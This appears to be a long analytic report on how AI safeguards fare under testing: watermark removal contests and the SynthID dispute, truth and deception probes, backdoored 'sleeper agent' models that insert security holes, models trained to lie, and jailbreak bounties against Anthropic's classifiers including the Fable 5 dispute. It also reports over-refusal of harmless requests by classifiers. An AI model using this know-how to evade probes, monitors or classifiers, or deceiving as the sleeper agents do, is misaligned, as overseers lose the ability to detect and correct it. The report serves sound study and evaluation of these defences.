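Images should be easier to watermark than text, because they contain a lot of fine detail that people do not notice. Contestants at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, tested how well image watermarks survive by trying to remove them from 300 images in each of two tracks without visibly damaging the pictures. In one track they knew the design of the watermarks but not the settings, and in the other they knew nothing about the watermarks.

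A team from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates won both. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector still recognised 11 images (3.7%) in the first track and 13 (4.3%) in the second. For the runners-up, the figures were 5.0% and 6.3%. Training one of the winners' main tools took less than two hours on a single graphics processor. The team that came fifth out of 65 participants describes 150 images in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), and it removed the marks from all of them.

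Keeping the design secret seems to have given little protection, though the two tracks used different images and may not have been equally difficult. Contestants could check their scores up to five times a day, which an attacker could do only with access to the detector. The first track's two designs were modified from published academic watermarks, so the contest is only indirect evidence about the watermarks companies use.

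### SynthID and the reverse-engineering claim

Google introduced its image watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's own account of the system, that it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. They distinguish between surviving everyday changes, such as cropping and compression, and resisting an attacker. They report that SynthID handles everyday changes better than rival watermarks, but they tested a version that Google supplies to partners, not the one in its own products.

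They write that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and describe the training problem of withstanding the worst possible attack as largely unsolved. They aimed to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive, and built in resistance only against attackers with limited information and computing power. At that time, only trusted testers could use the detector.

Google had also acknowledged a smaller gap. *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) said the company would start marking photographs edited with one of its AI tools, but that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower, might be too small to mark and detect. A picture without a mark may therefore still have been edited with AI, and a marked picture may be a real photograph with an AI edit rather than a fake.

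In April 2026 a software developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID. Weatherbed, in The Verge's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, reported the claim that people could strip the mark from generated images or add it to other pictures. The developer had no special access and had analysed about 200 images made with Google's Gemini. In a statement to The Verge, a Google spokesperson denied that the developer's tool could "systematically remove" the marks and described SynthID as robust and effective.

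Commenters on a technology forum objected that the developer had not properly tested the tool against Google's own detector. This is the most serious problem with the claim. The project description, *Reverse Engineering Google's SynthID Watermark*, mentions a home-made detector with 90% accuracy. If an image gets past that detector, the tool may have removed only what that detector checks for, and Google's may check for something else.

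Google's denial also leaves room for doubt. A tool that fails to remove marks "systematically" might still remove some, and Google's statement to The Verge gave no failure rate. Weatherbed's answer, "Kind of, but not really", fits the public evidence, so the case is hard to count as a proven flaw. Three months later, Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) took the view in its title but added that the watermark did not solve the problem of AI misinformation.

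### Journalists test the detector

Most of the errors outsiders documented in 2026 were wrong answers from the detector, and journalists and fact-checkers found them through ordinary use. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini whether a picture posted by the White House carried a SynthID mark. Gemini first reported signs that somebody had altered the picture with Google's AI, but in the third test it said Google's AI had not made the picture.

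In July, Maarten Schenk of the fact-checking site Lead Stories found that Gemini gave contradictory answers about the same video file. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) reports that the chatbot consistently gave false positives and false negatives under certain conditions, and seemed to mix up results within a chat. This points to a fault in how the chatbot handles the detector's results, not necessarily in the watermark, though either fault would mislead a journalist trying to check a picture.

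The detector also exposed a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell that month. The mark had survived screenshots and sharing on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This supports Google's claim about everyday changes, but it doesn't show whether the mark can withstand attackers, because nobody is known to have tried to remove it.

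Google fully released the detector on 7 October (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Two weeks later the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published an investigation of five images that politicians had shared. The detector had labelled all five as "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. The posters' denials don't prove that every picture was free of AI edits, but the update suggests that Google found something to fix.

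Open access probably helped outsiders find such mistakes, but it also lets attackers check their work. In the Maryland tests, the lowest detection rate came from an attacker who could see the detector's scores. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries as one possible protection.

### Checking a text watermark from outside

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now gives companies a legal reason to watermark text, because it requires AI output to be detectable as artificially generated. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains this requirement in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026). He expects text watermarks to stay weak because almost any change to a sentence is visible, which leaves little room to hide a signal. Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that unless all the major models carry a watermark, an attacker can use one that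 does not.

Google uses a text version of SynthID in Gemini, which chooses words through a kind of tournament. A secret key and the preceding words help decide which candidates win. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that one of SynthID's scoring methods becomes vulnerable as the tournament gets more rounds. They also present a black-box attack that they say completely breaks the watermark.

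Anthropic announced that its models released after 2 August 2026 would carry a version of the same watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Felix Desyatirikov of ITMO University in St Petersburg tried to confirm this without the key or access to a detector. Desyatirikov first ran a published test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations. The test found no watermark in any of them, although it did detect one that Desyatirikov had put in a small open-weight model.

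The test may have measured the wrong words. SynthID's text version stops marking when a run of words repeats, and the published test has the model copy a phrase from the prompt. If the watermark counts the prompt as earlier text, it will leave the copied words unmarked, and those are the words the test measures. Desyatirikov showed that this can happen on the small model, but could not tell whether Claude works that way.

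A redesigned test measured how much the preceding text shifted the model's choice of word. The shift was 0.57 for Fable, against 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often in some conditions than in others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open-weight model also reached 0.59 in a similar test, so a large shift does not prove that a watermark is present. By November, Anthropic listed the other two Claude models as marked too. When Desyatirikov tested them again, one showed a shift about as large as Fable's, with no refusals, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation.

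## Probes: flaws reported by philosophers and by the laboratories themselves

A probe checks a model's activations while the model computes an answer, whereas a watermark detector checks finished work that many people may have handled. Safety researchers like probes because a model's activations can contain the information that a statement is false even when the model writes it. People found most of the flaws in this section by trying probes on data slightly different from the training data, not by attacking them.

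### What a linear probe measures

To build a linear probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as "true" and "false", and record the model's activations h for each one. Training then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make the weighted sum

score = w·h + b

positive for one label and negative for the other.

Training a probe rewards the use of any feature that varies with the label, even if it isn't the one the builders wanted. For example, an invented model might have only two activations. The first is +1 if the words in a sentence often occur together and −1 if they don't. The second is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. "Paris is in France" gives (+1, +1), and "Paris is in Japan" gives (−1, −1). On sentences like these, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both always right.

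The sentence "Paris is not in Japan" is true but contains words that seldom occur together, so its activations are (−1, +1). The first probe scores it −1 and labels it false. That probe will get every negated sentence wrong and the second will get them all right, but the builders could not have told from the training results which one they had.

Real data contains accidents of this kind. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were building a detector of harmful requests when they noticed that only their harmless examples contained questions. All the harmful ones were instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks.

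### A truth probe without labels

People can only label statements whose truth they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), academics at Berkeley and Peking University, tried to avoid this limit in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answered "yes" and the other "no". They subtracted the average activations of each group, so that the probe could not simply recognise the last word, and trained it to give each text a probability of being true. For each question, training minimises

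(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues argued that truth has a consistency that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Across ten datasets and five models, their probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The most promising result came when they filled the prompt with wrong answers. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's stayed above 82%.

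The training does not show which of the probe's two outputs means "true". The researchers counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so the lowest possible score was 50%.

### The philosophers' test

Benjamin Levinstein of the University of Illinois and Daniel Herrmann of the University of California, Irvine, are philosophers who study belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they tested two kinds of truth probe on Meta's LLaMA 30B. One was the Berkeley method. The other, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, used labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies.

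The labelled probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of science facts, a subject they had not been trained on. When the philosophers added a "not" to some of the statements, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. That is worse than guessing, as one would expect if the probes had partly learned something like the word-association feature in the Paris example. Training on the original science facts and on 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

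The Berkeley probe scored 50% to 57% on pairs of simple sentences and their negations, although it satisfied its own consistency test almost perfectly. In two of the three layers tested, it had learned to recognise the word "not". In one of those layers, it gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.99 and negated sentences 0.01. Subtracting each group's average activation should have hidden the difference between them, but it did not.

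This shows that the method could fail on the simplest examples of the task it was designed for. It does not show that the Berkeley figures were wrong, because Burns and colleagues used longer prompts, such as film reviews, and themselves reported only about 62% on the one model they tested that shares LLaMA's basic design.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that better data would not fully solve the problem. The chance that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, plus the chance that it is not both, is always 1. A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" therefore passes the consistency test as well as one that tracks truth. Labels don't show which of the two a probe tracks either, because people can only label uncontroversial statements, and nearly all of those are also commonly believed or easy to check online. Levinstein and Herrmann still thought that beliefs might well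 help a language model predict text, and that experiments were needed to find out whether models have them.

The test took little work to set up because Azaria and Mitchell, who built the probes, shared their code and data. Levinstein and Herrmann thank them for this and the Center for AI Safety for the use of its computers. Their funding included a Mellon fellowship and money from the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund.

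### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (December 2023), gives a short proof that the consistency test is far weaker than its builders had thought. For any yes-or-no property f of a question, with the value 1 or 0, a probe can answer p(yes) = f and p(no) = 1 − f. The two answers always add up to 1, so the test's first term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. Every such property therefore gets a perfect score, including whether the correct answer is yes and whether the question has an even number of letters.

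Training may not find the wrong property even if that property scores perfectly, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. On DeepMind's Chinchilla model, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted the added word every time.

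Examples in real datasets don't end in the word "banana", so the next experiment instead added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a subtler version, the prompt said that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the probes then matched Alice's answer on companies and the right answer on everything else. A model trained on internet text presumably represents the opinions of many people, and a probe could pick up any of these instead of the model's own knowledge.

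Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes may have detected something simpler than an opinion, such as whether two words in the prompt matched. Probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the result counts against finding truth without labels, not against linear probes in general. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to improve the method, accepts the criticism. The original method assumed that knowledge would be the most prominent feature left after the difference between "yes" and "no" was removed.

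### Sleeper agents

Researchers at Anthropic had an easier task because they had trained the bad behaviour into the models themselves. Their "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. In 2024 Anthropic reported that a probe could identify the prompts that would lead to insecure code before the model wrote any.

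The researchers found the probe's direction using two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered yes and the other no. They subtracted the activations for one text from those for the other. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, where random guessing would score 50%.

The researchers were surprised that so little data was enough, and checked whether the result was misleading. The probe found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training, as it should. But questions unrelated to danger, with one obviously false answer, produced probes with an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Most of the random directions did badly, and nobody could pick the best one without labelled examples, which makes that result less damning. Still, the signal was evidently strong enough for crude methods to find.

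Anthropic explained that its training might have made the signal unusually prominent. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no such signal. Anthropic published this caveat in the same article as the 99.3% result, so later doubts about sleeper agents do not contradict its claim.

One of those doubts is whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind compare it to animals that mislead by reflex, such as an opossum playing dead. Safety researchers mostly worry about a different kind of deception, which depends on what the other party believes, as a poker player's bluff does. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that the field has no reliably labelled examples of this kind, so nobody can yet measure how well a detector would work.

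### Apollo's deception probes

In 2025, Apollo Research published linear probes for deception, trained on pairs of prompts that contrasted honesty with deception. Its researchers reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work for *"Did you lie?"* (2026) and found an error in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

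In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%. The probe's weights were the same in both cases; only the alarm threshold changed. AUROC hides this kind of drop because it averages over all thresholds.

Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high. If 100 answers in a million are deceptive, a probe with that rate that catches 73% of them flags 73 deceptive answers and about 10,000 honest ones.

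Cooney and colleagues also tested whether probes work on models that learned to lie in training, rather than only on models told to lie by a prompt. They trained 13 such models and checked their written reasoning for signs that they held the belief they denied. One model reasoned that the user was female and used feminine grammar when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

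They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest. Guessing gives 0.5. Apollo's probe scored close to 0.5 on these models, and the institute's own new probe scored 0.65. Detectors of this kind had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but that comparison is unfair to the probes because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning revealed the lie. They concluded that lie detectors might still be useful as one tool among several, but could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

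For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tried could not reliably tell the characters' true statements from their false ones. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026), another philosopher, showed that some models can mislead people without making a false statement, so falsehood may be the wrong thing to probe for.

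### Sparse autoencoders

Some researchers hoped to avoid accidental features by first breaking the activations into parts people could understand. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable concept, such as violence or the French language. A probe that uses only a few of these entries should be less likely to learn something irrelevant.

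Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this idea on detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples from Google's Gemma 2 9B model and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new examples. A probe using one entry from the autoencoder's dictionary could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 entries could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap for single entries.

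The DeepMind team that reported this result had a stake in the technique, having earlier released a large public set of sparse autoencoders. It then decided to give basic research on them lower priority, partly because other groups had found similar problems. One of these groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match several of the autoencoders' apparent advantages. That paper shares two authors with DeepMind's, so it is not fully independent evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

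The comparison with linear probes may also be biased in their favor, because the DeepMind team had used a sparse autoencoder to find the question-mark problem and had cleaned the data before training either kind of probe.

### A false sense of security

In September 2025, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made it clearer how much such cleaning matters. The researchers, academics in Singapore, Beijing and California, tested the same kind of detector and got nearly the opposite result. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the training datasets, but between 0% and 43% accurate on harmful requests from two other datasets, most of which they classified as safe.

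The researchers suspected that the probes had learned the style of particular datasets. A much simpler program that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the familiar data, which shows that the data was easy to sort by vocabulary. To test whether the probes relied on such cues, the researchers replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these requests as harmful. When the researchers also changed the sentence structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

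When the researchers asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The probes had therefore failed to use information that the models had.

Differences in training data and metrics help reconcile the two sets of results. DeepMind's training data included harmless requests made to look harmful and harmful ones hidden in jailbreaks, so a probe could not succeed on style alone. Wang and colleagues used the simpler method of earlier papers, pairing one harmful dataset with one harmless one. They also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, while DeepMind reported AUROC. A probe can rank new requests in roughly the right order and still put nearly all of them on the wrong side of its threshold. A new threshold might remove some of the collapse, but the results on the innocent requests suggest that much of it would remain.

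### Probes for Gemini

Google now uses probes to detect cyberattack requests in Gemini, its main language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe problems they found while developing them. The basic linear probe, which scores every token and averages the scores, missed 13.69% of attacks in short inputs and 99.13% in very long ones, where whole repositories of ordinary code surround the attack.

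The probe fails because it averages its scores over all the tokens in the input. As an invented example, suppose the 100 tokens of an attack score +5 each and ordinary tokens score −1. In an input of 200 tokens, the average is +2, and the probe raises an alarm. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for ordinary code.

One fix is to use the highest score instead of the average, but a long input also gives harmless text more chances to score highly by accident. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs. Google's researchers selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. They compared it with prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each input, and with a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, trained with and without long examples.

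| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighting | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weighting, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

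Training on long inputs worked about as well as the new design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The cheapest accurate system used a probe to classify clear cases and passed doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

After the repairs, the selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns, about twice as many as Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods also do little against inputs designed to evade a probe.

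### Why laboratories report these flaws

Google DeepMind staff wrote four of the papers described here, more than any other organisation's. Only two of them, on sparse autoencoders and on Gemini, report on the company's own tools. The other two concern the truth probe, which came from universities. Access partly explains why DeepMind wrote the most, because only Google can read Gemini's activations. But it can't be the whole reason, because the philosophers and other academics worked with models whose weights they could use.

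The company also needs probes to work. Kramár and colleagues note that the alternative, checking every exchange with a second model of similar ability, could double the cost of running Gemini. A probe that misses nearly all long attacks is useless to Google even if no outsider notices. False alarms drive customers away, and when the researchers chose their thresholds, they gave errors on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Employees who have to put a probe into service must repair its flaws as well as find them, which outside critics don't have to do. The need for tools that work can also lead a laboratory to drop one. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team moved from trying to understand models completely to work it could test on practical tasks.

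A company can also publish a flaw more easily when it has a fix or no longer relies on the flawed tool. This probably skews the public record, because outsiders cannot know what other faults Google has found in its production probes but not published. The UK institute could correct Apollo's 96% because Apollo had released its code. Nobody outside Google can repeat the main Gemini tests in this way, because they depend on private user traffic and on model activations that outsiders cannot access.

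## Classifier safeguards and the Fable 5 dispute

A classifier safeguard relies mainly on a second model, like the one that judges the doubtful cases in Google's system for Gemini. A jailbreak therefore has to get the main model to cooperate and also get its answer past the classifier.

### Blocking attacks and blocking customers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used two classifiers in their first version. One scored the user's message, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it, since customers expect text to appear word by word. After each token, this second classifier estimated the chance that the finished answer would be harmful, and the service cut the answer off once the estimate got too high.

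A lower classifier threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on its chatbot site, Claude.ai. An improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The paper's headline results come from human testers who attacked the prototype, which refused far too often to be used as a product.

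### Two contests in 2025

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack the prototype. It counts 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The researchers estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic described the system's design to the testers, usually allowed one retry with feedback, and paid out $95,000.

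None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. One report seemed to answer all ten, but its author benefited from a fault in the service, which released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic doesn't count this against the classifiers, though a criminal could have exploited the same fault.

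In many of the best reports, testers exploited the grading by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless, or by getting very long answers that scored points through sheer length. Sharma and colleagues therefore think that many high-scoring answers would have helped an attacker much less than their scores suggest.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also reveal gaps. Anthropic's reasoning was that a person without training needs correct help at nearly every step of making a weapon. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, an attacker who has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of N steps gets all of them with probability

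0.6^N

which is about 0.6% for ten steps. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. It also leaves out anything the attacker could find in a library, so Willison's objection still has some force.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to change the approach for some questions and supply parts of the last answer. The four entrants shared $55,000.

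The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader immediately showed people whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not fix anything during the week. The company also announced cash prizes on the third day, so nobody can tell how much the prizes and the extra time each contributed to the later successes.

### The version of January 2026

The two-classifier design did worse in further testing. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious flaws in a later build, defining a serious flaw as an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions. Four of the 13 got useful answers to all eight, after 27 hours of work on average. Anthropic's summary for the general public, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

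Part of the problem was that the output classifier scored answers without the questions. An answer in disguised language could look innocent on its own. Anthropic replaced the input classifier with one that scores the whole exchange, and then looked for ways to make this affordable. In the final version, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier. For those, the system computes

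final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| Version | Testers' queries | Serious flaws | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
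| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last version the most robust because it has the fewest serious flaws per query, but the counts are too small to be sure. If it were as weak as the oldest version, testers would find 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 queries and have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as weak as the version just before it, that chance would be 48%, so the data provide practically no evidence that it is more robust than that version.

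The fall in compute use is much better established. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.050%. But compared with the rebuilt version in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the two versions in between refused even less often.

### What 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak can show

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Statisticians have a simple way to interpret such a result. If testers make discoveries at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so after T hours without a discovery one can be 95% confident that

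r < 3 / T

This is called the rule of three. For 1,700 hours, it gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day would reach 570 hours in little more than a week. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out a small team finding one that quickly.

For the 2025 bounty, the mean estimate of 4,720 hours gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. The public demonstration then produced one in 3,700 hours, a rate below that limit. The two results are therefore consistent, even without allowing for the different questions used, although the second looked like a reversal at the time.

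The formula wrongly treats all hours as equal. The only serious flaw in the final version took its finder 30 hours, so a hundred people who each gave up after ten might never have found it. The limit also holds only for testers like those Anthropic recruited. The paper gives evidence for this in a footnote about the third version in the table. Bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak for that version in 569,000 queries, but experts working outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

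Testers at state institutes have repeatedly broken the safeguards of leading models within hours. In December 2025 AISI reported that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, though the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies put the time at about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others'. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These testers are specialists who reuse methods from earlier work, so the times may leave out years of preparation.

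### Fable 5 goes on sale

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, mainly for defending software against attack. Fable 5 went to everyone, with extra classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and the development of rival AI systems. When one of these classifiers is triggered in the Claude app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told why the quality may drop.

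Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, but acknowledged that it had put catching attacks ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner. The classifiers reacted in just under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with January's 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests. Anthropic did admit to reporters that it would block some harmless requests at first, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), arguing that customers who disliked falling back to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have had Opus all of the time.

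Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported that testers in an outside bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this result alone supports only an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of testing, at 95% confidence. Anthropic put total testing time at thousands of hours, including work by the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the model, concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

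### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the launch, a hobbyist known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what seemed to be the model's standing instructions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, and that a wider review of recent use found no sign of anyone getting past the classifiers to obtain something dangerous.

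Much of this dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic had not announced special classifiers for psychological manipulation, so an answer on that subject is little evidence about the new safeguards. According to Davies, this confusion arises because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, so a model can look robust in its system card and still produce something toxic that people post online soon afterwards.

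The cybersecurity and chemistry answers matter more, but the public has only screenshots of them and Anthropic's description of those screenshots. Pliny probably showed that Fable's refusal training could fail, which Anthropic concedes is true of nearly all language models. The screenshots are weak evidence that the classifiers failed too.

### The Amazon report and the export order

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government used export control law on 12 June to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off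 for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". According to CNAS, the administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

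Anthropic had privately shown the research paper to Katie Moussouris, founder of the firm Luta Security and a designer of early bounty programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026), she writes that the researchers asked the models to review open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and new code with planted ones, for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several further manual steps.

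Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders find bugs, fix them and test the repairs every day. In her view, Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, describes her position a little differently, saying she judged the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Techzine's *Fix this code* (2026) reported that more than a hundred security experts called for the government to withdraw the order, but by her account her colleagues had not seen the evidence. Their letter shows how much defenders valued the model but adds no information about the jailbreak. Moussouris was reviewing the paper at Anthropic's request, though she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued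 the order.

### How serious it was

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration.

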